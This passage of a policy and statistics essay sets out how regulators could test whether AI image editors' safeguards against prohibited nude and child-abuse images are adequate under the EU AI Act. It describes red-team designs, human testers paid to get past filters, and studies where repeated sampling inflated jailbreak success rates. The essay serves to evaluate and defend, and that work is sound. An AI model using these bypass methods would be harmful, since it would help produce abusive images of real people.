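If "in each specific case" meant each individual request, a single prohibited picture could prove the safeguards inadequate, and the words "sufficiently reduce the likelihood" would have no purpose. The phrase more plausibly means that authorities should judge each system on its own facts. This reading counts against a single failure rate for every product, but an authority could still set different rates for hosted editors and downloadable models.

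On this reading, the standard in recital 12 is a measured result, with the state of the art as a minimum that rises over time. How much remaining misuse an authority should tolerate is a separate question.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of 2 December are the obvious place to make this more precise. The Commission says they complement its existing guidelines on prohibited practices and explain how the new bans apply. The earlier guidelines also came after the rules they explained. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025) reports that the Act's original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and that the Commission issued draft guidelines two days later.

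Under those 2025 guidelines, providers should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. "Verifiable" supports the view that a provider needs evidence, not just good intentions. "Feasible and proportionate" gives the provider more leeway than recital 12 does.

Guidelines cannot settle the matter permanently, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 2025 guidelines are non-binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states. In practice, the new guidelines will still influence enforcement, because an authority would find it awkward to fine a provider for following the Commission's published advice. The consultation is a chance to ask for a definite answer on what "align" means and on the baseline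 for "reduce". Providers will also want to know whether they may cite cost as a justification, a point on which a leading medical device standard conflicted with EU law for years.

### Cost in medical device law

Article 5 does not mention cost, but Article 50(2) of the same Act does. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content with methods that are effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out both provisions, and the difference between them suggests that the legislators left cost out of Article 5 deliberately. A provider could answer that "reasonable" includes cost in ordinary legal usage, and that a ban that ignored cost might be disproportionate.

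Medical device makers had a similar dispute. Most follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Under the standard, the manufacturer identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each is. It compares the estimates with criteria for acceptable risk it set in advance, adds protection where a risk is too high, and checks that the protection works and creates no new danger. It then judges the remaining risk as a whole and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

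The 2007 edition included guidance on reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This idea comes from British safety law, where a court held in 1949 that an employer may stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. EU law at the time required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and made no allowance for cost.

In 2012, European standards bodies reissued the standard with its main text unchanged but added annexes listing where it departed from EU law. Under these annexes, a manufacturer could not use economic arguments to leave a risk in place, and it had to reduce even the risks that the standard let it dismiss as negligible.

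Taken literally, a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" has no limit. An engineer can always add another alarm to an infusion pump, but nurses who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the current law on medical devices, therefore requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may stop when another precaution would do patients more harm than good, but may not reject a precaution only because it is expensive. Cost still matters indirectly, because the law also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a measure that hardly anyone can afford is unlikely to become part of it.

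For an image editor, the corresponding limit would be the harm that a stricter safeguard does to lawful users. Suppose a stricter filter in the running example would cut prohibited results from 100 a day to 50, but wrongly refuse another 5,000 lawful edits a day. It would then refuse 100 more lawful edits for each prohibited result it prevents. The provider should accept this if the refused edits are to beach holiday photos, but look for a better filter if they are to images that doctors need.

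The comparison with medicine is also limited because a patient usually bears a device's risk and receives its benefit, whereas an image editor benefits its users and the company but harms someone who may never have heard of the product. The balance should therefore be stricter than in medicine, and the provider's costs are a weak reason to accept more victims. Small companies have less reason to complain than it may seem, because the Act already adjusts the penalty for their size. As Jarovsky explains, their maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, while for large companies it is the higher. Cost should probably decide between two safeguards that work equally well, but it should not justify using one that works badly.

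### Where a consent checkbox ranks

Medical device law also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Annex I requires manufacturers to start with safe design and manufacture, then add protective measures such as alarms for the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and training. EU machinery law has the same order, so a manufacturer should first try to design a machine that needs no exposed blade, then put a guard over the blade, and only then rely on a warning sticker.

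Recital 12 names its measures without ranking them, but the order of safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings suits them well. Safe design would include training a model on data without sexual images, or leaving out a function that the product does not need. Filters and account suspensions are protective measures. A checkbox where the user confirms that everyone in the photograph has consented belongs with the warnings.

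Because of its position, a provider could not offer the checkbox in place of a filter that it was able to build. The checkbox also should not improve the provider's score. The 2012 annexes are a useful precedent, since they barred manufacturers from counting information for users as a reduction in risk.

If the user lied when ticking the box, the tick may help to show that the misuse was deliberate, which could matter to the police, but it doesn't show that the provider's safeguards were adequate.

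Putting safe design before filters needs some care with image models, because design measures can also block legitimate uses. A model trained without images of naked bodies may be useless for medical illustration, while a filter can make exceptions for approved hospitals. A provider that skips a design measure for such a reason should have to record it and show that its filter provides equivalent protection.

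### Rules without a pass mark in Britain and Minnesota

Some legislators avoid having to define an adequate safeguard by banning the tool or its use outright. In Minnesota, a bill that state senator Erin Maye Quade introduced in 2025 forbade anyone who controls a website, app or program to let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. As introduced, the bill had no exemption for providers with adequate safeguards, so in effect it set a measured result and tolerated no failures. Such a rule is easy to state and to apply to a dedicated undressing app, but it could put a careful general-purpose provider in breach if a user got around its safeguards even once.

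In Britain, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police officers on new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which cover tools that create or share fake intimate images. The name of the offence suggests that officers should consider what kind of tool someone has made or supplied. If an app advertises undressing, they can classify it without measuring anything. General image editors are harder to classify this way because the same product may be harmless or dangerous depending on its safeguards.

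Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has dealt with a closer equivalent of "adequate". The Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. In guidance from January 2025, Ofcom explained the phrase through four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age under test conditions.
- Robustness is how well it does so in real or unexpected conditions, including attempts to get around it.
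- Reliability means that the method gives reproducible results and rests on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness means that it avoids or minimises bias, for instance between users with different skin tones.

Ofcom added examples of methods that could be highly effective, such as matching a face to a photo ID, and of methods that could not, such as a box on which users declare that they are over 18. The same reasoning applies to a consent checkbox. Ofcom chose not to set a minimum accuracy for now because it considered the evidence too limited.

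The criteria have been precise enough for some enforcement. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for failing to use age checks. The following month it fined AVS Group, which operated 18 pornography sites, £1 million for lacking highly effective ones. But a site with no age check is an easy case. A better test of whether Ofcom can manage without a numerical threshold would be two sites that use the same kind of face scan, one of which wrongly admits twice as many children as the other.

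The Commission could adopt much of this for Article 5. It could define adequacy by accuracy in tests, robustness against foreseeable misuse and reproducible results, and add the false refusal rate, which Ofcom's criteria do not capture directly. It could also rule out weak measures by name, beginning with the checkbox. Most importantly, it could require providers to report their results on a common test before it sets any pass mark, so that authorities can look up the state of the art. With these criteria, an authority could quickly identify an editor with no filter, but it would still need a numerical pass mark to decide a borderline case like Grok in the spring of 2026.

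## Designing a repeatable test of a safeguard

A common test is useful to a regulator only if its result depends on the product, not on who ran it. Red-teaming seldom meets this condition, because a few skilled people try whatever occurs to them for a week or two and write up what they found. This is a good way to discover problems nobody had thought of, but a second team with different habits would find different ones, and neither team could tell a regulator how often the safeguard fails.

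Measurement engineers call a test repeatable if one laboratory gets about the same result when it runs the test again, and reproducible if a different laboratory also gets about that result. A test used for certification needs to be both, since otherwise providers would choose the laboratory with the least thorough testers.

### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Companies and researchers publish attack success rates, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that product rankings based on these rates often rely on tests that measured different things. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

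One re-examined study reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. But the new method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the established one got a single answer. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will contain at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time. The two published rates therefore can't show which method is better.

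The team also put unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight chatbot from Meta, 50 times each. Under one configuration of the model, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods reached 88%. The two studies did not use identical graders, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success that seems to come from an attacker's skill may just come from repeated attempts.

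That earlier study also counted some harmless requests as harmful. Ten of its 160 requests were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless. Another request, filed under adult content, asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not be a safeguard failure.

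The arithmetic in these text examples also applies to pictures. To make rates comparable, a standard has to specify what counts as success, which requests the test draws on and in what proportions, what the testers may use, and how to combine separate attempts into one result. Laboratories should also report the grader's errors separately for each product, because a grader that misjudges one product's output more often can make two equally safe products look different. Running more trials makes the comparison more precise but does not correct any of these problems.

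### A metal cylinder in place of a child

Toy regulators had to solve a similar problem, because they can't test choking hazards on children. The Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2025), a text of the new EU toy safety regulation, sets a general requirement that toys pose no risk of choking. Manufacturers must consider both intended and foreseeable use, and allow for children being less careful than adults.

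EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, sets out a repeatable test for small parts that could choke a child. For a toy meant for children under three, the laboratory drops it five times from 85 centimetres onto a hard surface. It then twists the parts that a child could grip and pulls on them with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine litres of water. The toy fails if anything that comes off fits entirely inside the small-parts cylinder, a gauge that represents a small child's throat and is 31.7 millimetres wide with a sloping floor.

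Laboratories test a teddy bear's eye by pulling it with 90 newtons for ten seconds. No child pulls in exactly this way, but the test only has to fail most of the toys that would hurt someone. It works because laboratories in Lisbon and Shenzhen will get nearly the same result, the manufacturer can run it before paying for a certificate, and no child is put at risk.

The cylinder misses some hazards. A ball slightly too wide for it can still block a child's airway, so EN 71-1 has a separate, larger gauge for balls. A choking test also can't detect the danger of strong magnets. If a child swallows two, they may attract each other through the wall of the intestine and perforate it. The new regulation has specific requirements for magnets, and it keeps a general safety requirement for hazards that no specific rule covers.

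A more basic difference from toy testing under EN 71-1 is that people who want to undress a classmate in a photograph will look for whatever the test left out, and tell each other when they find it. A test for an image editor therefore needs a fixed part and a human part. In the fixed part, every laboratory submits the same requests and photographs in the same way. In the human part, people try to get past the safeguards under set conditions, which is less repeatable but can find weaknesses that the fixed part misses. The laboratory should report the two results separately, because an average would hide how the editor performed on each part.

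### The pool of requests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sets out five steps in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and then explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

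The order is sensible, particularly the rule that the requirement comes before the evidence. But the framework helps each developer make a case for its own system, so it leaves open most of the choices that two laboratories would have to make the same way. It also covers harmful information and actions in general rather than images specifically. A certificate under Article 5 would need a more detailed protocol for the third step.

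The protocol starts with a pool of test requests. For the image-editing service in the running example, each request would consist of a photograph, an instruction and sometimes a few earlier turns of conversation. Requests could come from complaints, moderators' records and research on public misuse. Providers may suggest requests but should not choose them. Two reviewers should then confirm that fulfilling each request would produce something Article 5 prohibits, and drop any they cannot agree on.

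The mix of requests in the test pool matters as much as the individual requests. Suppose the service lets through 0.5% of blunt requests and 10% of indirectly worded ones. If 80% of the pool is blunt, the service's failure rate is 2.4%. If the pool is split evenly, the rate is 5.25%, although the service hasn't changed.

Ideally, the mix of test requests would match real misuse, but nobody knows that mix well, and it changes whenever a new method spreads. A standard could instead set each category's share by convention and require a separate result for each category, so that an authority can reweight the results when better data become available. Within each category, the laboratory should draw requests at random, so that neither a lenient laboratory nor a hostile one can choose the requests that suit it.

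### Languages and media

The EU has 24 official languages, and users also write in many others, such as Turkish, Arabic and Ukrainian. A safeguard may work much better in English than in Maltese, and an average across languages would hide the difference. If Maltese made up 1% of the test items and the service failed on 30% of them, those failures would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Anyone with a translation program can write a request in Maltese, so people outside Malta could exploit the weakness too.

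Running the full test in every language would be expensive. A cheaper design runs it in a few widely used languages and tests a smaller random sample of the requests in all the others, then extends the test in any language where the safeguard does poorly on the sample. Native speakers should rewrite the requests instead of translating them word for word, because people rarely use dictionary terms when they make such requests.

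The photographs need similar variety in the sex, skin tone and build of the people shown, the number of people, and the picture quality. Article 5 also covers video and audio. A good result for still pictures is weak evidence of how well a safeguard works on either, so a service that offers them needs a separate test for each.

### Testers, time and tries

The certificate should cover misuse by an untrained adult with an hour and ordinary consumer tools, including AI. To make the test repeatable, a standard would have to specify how laboratories recruit such people, what written briefing they get and when they stop, for instance after an hour or 20 attempts, whichever comes first. It should also specify their pay. A bonus for each success seems necessary, because a bored tester on a flat fee will give up sooner than someone with a grudge.

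The laboratory should log every attempt and the time of each tester's first success. It can use the log to calculate the failure rate per attempt, the share of testers who succeeded, and the effort they needed. Effort is useful to measure because a safeguard that can be bypassed can still deter people. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* includes an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) in which a hypothetical developer uses its red-teamers' effort to estimate how many misusers would be deterred.

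The best AI assistant available to testers in January may be well behind by December, and testers who use its successor may do better against an unchanged safeguard. The standard should therefore list the permitted tools and their versions, and the list must be updated at least once a year.

Even with all this fixed, results will vary between human testers. Before a standard takes effect, several laboratories should test the same unchanged system and compare results, a procedure engineers call a ring trial. A downloaded open-weight model with a fixed set of filters would suit this because nobody can update it between tests. If testers succeed 10% of the time in one laboratory and 30% in another, the instructions are too loose, and no authority should use the test to distinguish a provider at 15% from one at 20%.

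### Access to the system

Testing through the public interface shows what an ordinary user would get. It also makes cheating harder if the laboratory uses ordinary accounts and does not announce itself. A provider that sets up a special connection for testers can apply stricter filters to it, much as Volkswagen made its exhaust controls stricter during emissions tests. EU market surveillance authorities can already acquire product samples under a cover identity. A private laboratory lacks this power, so it would need the provider to agree in advance to unannounced tests.

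The test needs a separate rule for account suspension. If a service suspends users after ten blocked requests, a laboratory that sends 5,000 requests from one account will learn only that the account was suspended. If the provider exempts the laboratory from suspension, the test leaves out one of the safeguards listed in recital 12. A better method is to give each simulated misuser a separate account and count any attempts left after a suspension as blocked, unless opening a new account is easy enough that a persistent misuser would do it.

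Testers with access to the provider's logs can see whether the request filter, the model or the output filter stopped a request, and so whether the service depends on a single filter that might fail. They can also see which version of the system was running. Providers often change their hosted systems, so two laboratories that test a month apart may be testing different versions.

### The grader's rules and the secret portion

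Graders need written rules and a set of agreed examples, including hard cases such as thong bikinis, stylised bodies and edits of pictures that were already nude. They should have to classify these examples correctly before starting work. Two people should then grade each doubtful output independently, with the original photograph beside it and without knowing whose product made it, and a third should settle disagreements. If the third cannot decide, the laboratory can report the failure rate both with and without the unresolved cases. A program can sort the easy outputs if the standard specifies which version to use, though its mistakes affect how many trials the test needs.

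Once a test is public, providers can train their safeguards to pass it. techUK (2024), a British industry association, reported that the UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results. The institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Complete secrecy would be hard to defend for a certificate, which does label them, because a provider facing a fine is entitled to know what kind of test it failed.

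Splitting the pool would satisfy both needs. The rules, the categories and a practice set would be public, while the result would depend on a secret set written to the same specification. A provider that scores far better on the practice set than on the secret one has probably tuned its filter to the practice set.

Secret test items do not stay secret for long, because the operator of a hosted service receives every test request and can study it afterwards. The laboratory should therefore use each secret item only once with each provider and later move it to the practice set. With an open-weight model, the laboratory can run the whole test on its own computers, so the provider never sees the items.

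### Lawful requests and false refusals

A service that refuses everything would score perfectly on prohibited requests, so the test also needs lawful ones. The most informative lawful requests closely resemble prohibited ones. For example, the laboratory could pair each request to undress the woman in a photograph with a request to dress her in a winter coat. A filter that reacts only to the photograph or to the word "dress" would treat both requests the same way and get one of them wrong.

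Recital 12 suggests further lawful requests, such as virtual clothes try-ons, medical images, nudes that show no identifiable person, and brightened versions of existing intimate pictures. A general editing service may refuse some of these by policy, so the test should report results separately for each category.

Such a set is deliberately difficult, so its result does not reflect customers' everyday experience. Suppose the service wrongly refuses 5% of these lookalike requests but only 0.05% of ordinary edits. The first rate would imply almost 500,000 wrongful refusals across its 9,990,000 lawful edits a day, and the second about 5,000. The laboratory needs a random sample of ordinary edits to estimate how many customers are wrongly refused, and the lookalikes to test how well the safeguard tells similar requests apart.

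The test should send prohibited and lawful requests through the same kinds of account in the same period, in random order. Otherwise a provider could run strict filters for one half of the test and relaxed ones for the other.

### Testing for material that nobody may produce

A tester who gets past a safeguard against child sexual abuse material creates that material, which is a serious crime in most countries whatever the tester's reason. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), about a bill then before Parliament, the British Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that companies faced a legal bar or serious legal risk if they tested for such output, and so could not find out when their safeguards failed.

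The red-teaming exception in recital 13 of the European Union's amending regulation covers tests of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law recognises a "without right" defence. Under recital 15, the new prohibitions do not prevent prosecution under criminal law. A laboratory therefore still needs a defence in the law of the country where it works. The same test might be lawful in one member state and a crime in another, which would make it harder for two laboratories to run it alike.

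In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for people the government has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a criminal offence to break them, charge a fee, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The defences can cover offences such as making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults, so one authorisation could cover tests of safeguards against both.

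The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only after the government has made regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorised the testers. Until then, a British laboratory that generates such an image has no defence under section 111.

The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which collects reports of online abuse material, as possible testers. In the Lords debate of 27 November 2025, Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported plans for an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers, who could find the work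 distressing.

Licensing is slower than the EU's approach and gives ministers control over who may test, which could shut out critical researchers. It is probably still the better model for certification, because a laboratory would know before the test that its staff were not committing a crime.

### Proxy tests

A laboratory without legal protection for generating prohibited output has to use proxies, which are tests that measure something lawful instead. One option is to have the provider's system process a request up to the point where it would start generating, log the decision and stop. The share of requests that reach this point is an upper limit on the failure rate, since an output filter might have caught some of the images. This method requires access to the system's internals and cannot test refusals that occur only during generation.

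The laboratory can also test how well the system recognises children, using lawful photographs of clothed people whose ages it knows. Output filters are harder to test because they have to recognise the illegal material itself. The police already hold such material, and the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database contains millions of files, according to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Authorised staff could run a provider's filter over a sample inside the secure facility and report only how many files it missed. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because older photographs may not resemble what a current image model produces.

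Such partial results can be multiplied together only if the filters' errors are independent. In that case, if the request filter and the output filter each miss 10% of cases, both will miss 1%. But an unusual case may well get past both filters, so the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%. Certifiers should state when a certificate is based on proxies and give the upper figure unless the provider has evidence for a lower one.

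### Donated photographs

For intimate pictures of adults, testing with real people who consent is better than using proxies. The consent of the person depicted makes the picture lawful under Article 5, but people willing to give it are hard to find. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an article in Indicator, tested ten undressing sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid misusing anyone's photograph. None of the sites rejected it on content grounds. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so a site could claim that it would have refused a photograph of a real person. That claim is hard to believe, but a test with an invented person cannot disprove it.

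Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either full visibility into how these sites process uploads or a legal safe harbour (protection from liability for people who meet set conditions) for tests with real photographs donated for the purpose. Donated photographs would suit a certification test well. The output is lawful because the donor has agreed to the edit, but the service cannot detect this consent and should refuse as it would for a stranger's photograph.

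Donors should be adults who understand that a successful test produces a realistic nude picture of them, and they must consent specifically to this. They may later withdraw consent, so the laboratory must be able to find and delete every copy. A contract can require an established provider to delete its copies too. An anonymous undressing site may keep the photograph and the result even if it promises to delete them, which is a serious risk to ask volunteers to accept. For those sites, regulators would do better to demand access to the processing, or to rely on the sites' advertised purpose, which makes testing their safeguards unnecessary.

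A laboratory would also need a steady supply of donors, since a provider could learn to recognise faces that appear in every test. Donated photographs would let it test the adult safeguard from end to end, but they cannot be used to test the safeguard against child sexual abuse material, which would still depend on authorisation or proxies. The two failure rates on a certificate would therefore not rest on equally direct evidence.

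## Deciding how many trials a certificate needs

A bad image editor can pass even a well-designed test by luck if the test contains too few requests. A certifier can therefore credibly claim a low failure rate only after enough trials, each of which is a prohibited request with a graded result. Most of the examples here use a 1% limit to keep the arithmetic simple, which leaves open whether the law should tolerate that rate.

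### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an editor fulfils 1% of the requests in the test pool. It blocks a randomly drawn request with probability 0.99, and *n* in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. For 100 requests that probability is still 37%, so a test with no failures would be weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For 299 requests it drops just below 5%, so a laboratory that has seen no failures in 299 requests can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

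For any limit *p*, the laboratory needs the smallest number of trials *n* that brings (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05 or less. This is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which gives 299 trials for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Dividing three by the limit gives almost the same numbers. If a person takes a minute to grade each output, grading takes about five hours at 1% and 500 hours at 0.01%.

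The 95% means that an editor with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The share of certificates that are undeserved also depends on which editors apply. Suppose 100 editors take the test, of which 90 have a true failure rate of 1% and ten never fail. Four or five of the 90 would pass along with the ten that never fail, so almost a third of the certificates would be undeserved.

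Each rate that a certificate states separately needs its own trials. Running 299 trials in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 7,176 in total. Running 299 in each of three languages and 59 in each of the other 21 would reduce the total to 2,136, but 59 clean trials show only that the rate is below 5%.

### The provider's risk

The 299-trial plan rejects many editors that meet the 1% limit. An editor with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time (0.995^299), and one with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an editor would need a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. Testing each category separately makes this worse. An editor with a rate of 0.1% in all 24 languages would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing a 299-trial test in every language.

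Factories have long dealt with this problem through acceptance sampling, in which an inspector judges a whole batch from a sample. The inspector accepts the batch if the number of defective items does not exceed a fixed "acceptance number", a term that *7 CFR Part 43* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines for American inspectors. A laboratory can likewise set a permitted number of failures. It then calculates the probability of seeing no more than that number if the true failure rate is 1%, and increases the number of trials until this probability falls to 5%.

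| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% | 5% |

All four plans protect the public equally well against an editor with a 1% failure rate. Requiring zero failures mostly makes the result more random for good products, although certifying a product that produced five prohibited pictures during its test may look scandalous.

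Regulators can set in advance both the risk of failing a good product and the risk of passing a bad one. EU rules on gas appliances do this for batch inspections. A batch must have a 95% chance of acceptance at a defect rate between 0.5% and 1.5%, and a 5% chance at a rate between 5% and 10%. WELMEC's *Guide 8.10* (2018), which covers sampling plans for measuring instruments, calls the level that should seldom pass the "limiting quality". If an authority wanted editors with a 0.5% failure rate to pass 95% of the time and editors with a 1% failure rate to fail 95% of the time, the laboratory would need about 3,140 trials and could allow up to 22 failures.

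A standard should specify which of the two levels its figure refers to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medical gloves for leaks with an "acceptable quality level" of 1.5% for surgeons' gloves and 2.5% for examination gloves. Batches at these levels pass about 95% of the time, and somewhat worse batches often pass too, so the figure mainly protects the manufacturer. The FDA may still refuse entry to a shipment that fails the inspection. For Article 5, the headline figure should be the limiting quality, because victims need to know how bad a certified editor could be.

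### Stopping early

A laboratory using the plan that permits five failures can stop testing at the sixth, since the editor can no longer pass. If an editor fulfils 5% of prohibited requests, the laboratory would typically stop after about 120 trials instead of running all 1,049.

Stopping early to award a pass is riskier. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes teams that watch a reliability dashboard and release their product when the number looks good. A confidence level calculated for a fixed number of trials does not account for these repeated checks, each of which is another chance for an unreliable product to pass by luck.

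A sequential plan is designed to let the laboratory check the results repeatedly during the test. In a simple version, the laboratory starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.009 after each blocked request and by 0.1 after each failure, and passes the editor if the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at a true failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1% (0.999/0.99 for a block, 0.001/0.01 for a failure). If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs.

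An editor with no failures passes this test after 332 trials, 33 more than under the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 255 trials. An editor with a true failure rate of 0.1% will eventually pass, after about 445 trials on average. The laboratory can cap the number of trials without weakening the guarantee, because a cap only makes passing harder.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the sequential rule. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general rule, which stops once a confidence band around the observed rate lies entirely on one side of the limit. Under its formula, an editor would need about 32,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. The band is valid, but it doesn't take into account that results vary much less when failures are rare.

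### Retesting until a pass

An editor with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If its provider repeats the test with fresh requests, the chance of at least one pass rises to 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. The provider could then publish only the passing result, and the certificate would no longer provide 95% confidence, even though every calculation was correct.

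According to the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), inspectors have also found drug makers that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". Under this nonbinding guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance. If they find no laboratory or calculation error behind a failure, they should report all the results, and a later pass does not cancel the failure.

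A certification scheme could require providers to register each attempt before it begins, whichever laboratory runs it. It could still allow retests by dividing the 5% among the permitted attempts. With three attempts, each gets a third of the 5% and needs 408 clean trials instead of 299. A provider that has repaired its filter deserves a new test, but it should have to document the repair so that a trivial update doesn't reset the count.

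The same problem arises when a provider tests 20 filter settings and submits the one that did best. *When Does Learning to Stop Help* (2026), a paper on limiting the errors of AI reasoning models, tests settings in a fixed order from most to least cautious and stops at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of certifying an unsafe setting at the chosen level. The method would suit an image editor well, because the provider wants the most permissive filter that still passes.

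### Near-identical requests

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent. If a laboratory tries 299 rewordings of one request on the same photograph, it learns very little about how the editor handles anything other than that request and photograph.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of requests in a group of similar ones and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that even a *ρ* of 0.1 produces a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. A laboratory that used groups of 25 would therefore need about 1,017 clean trials to match 299 independent ones.

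The loss can be larger in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users, collected 8,830 responses by giving the same 350 prompts to several versions of the models. Those responses provided only about as much statistical information as 1,716 independent ones.

Sampling several responses per prompt can also lead to errors in calculating the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* re-examines a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 responses would give a much lower rate, 0.24%, but would mix a count of prompts with a count of responses.

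A test without failures contains no information about *ρ*, so the laboratory has to estimate it from earlier tests. That estimate may be unreliable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual corrections understate uncertainty when the items come from only a few sources, and that AI evaluations often use two to ten. It is safer to draw a new photograph and a separately written request for each trial, and to use rewordings only to study failures already found.

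### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grading program makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

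*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by splitting the flagged outputs into real failures and harmless outputs flagged by mistake. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.5% of outputs. The true failure rate is 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. In 10,000 outputs, the grader would catch about 50 of the 56 real failures and wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,944 harmless outputs, so about two thirds of the flagged outputs would be false alarms.

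False alarms make an unchecked grader useless for a plan that allows no failures. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 has a 5% chance of getting through 299 harmless outputs without a false alarm, so it would wrongly fail a perfect editor 95% of the time.

The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity when rates are low. If the specificity in the example were 0.985, the true rate would be zero, and if it were 0.995, the true rate would be 1.1%. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human-checked harmless outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity are both poor, because the denominator is close to zero. In *AILuminate* (2025), a paper on its chatbot safety benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons expected grader error to be large relative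 to other uncertainties, and reported that false alarms were much more likely than missed failures.

AI graders tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent graders would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent graders on text tasks. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

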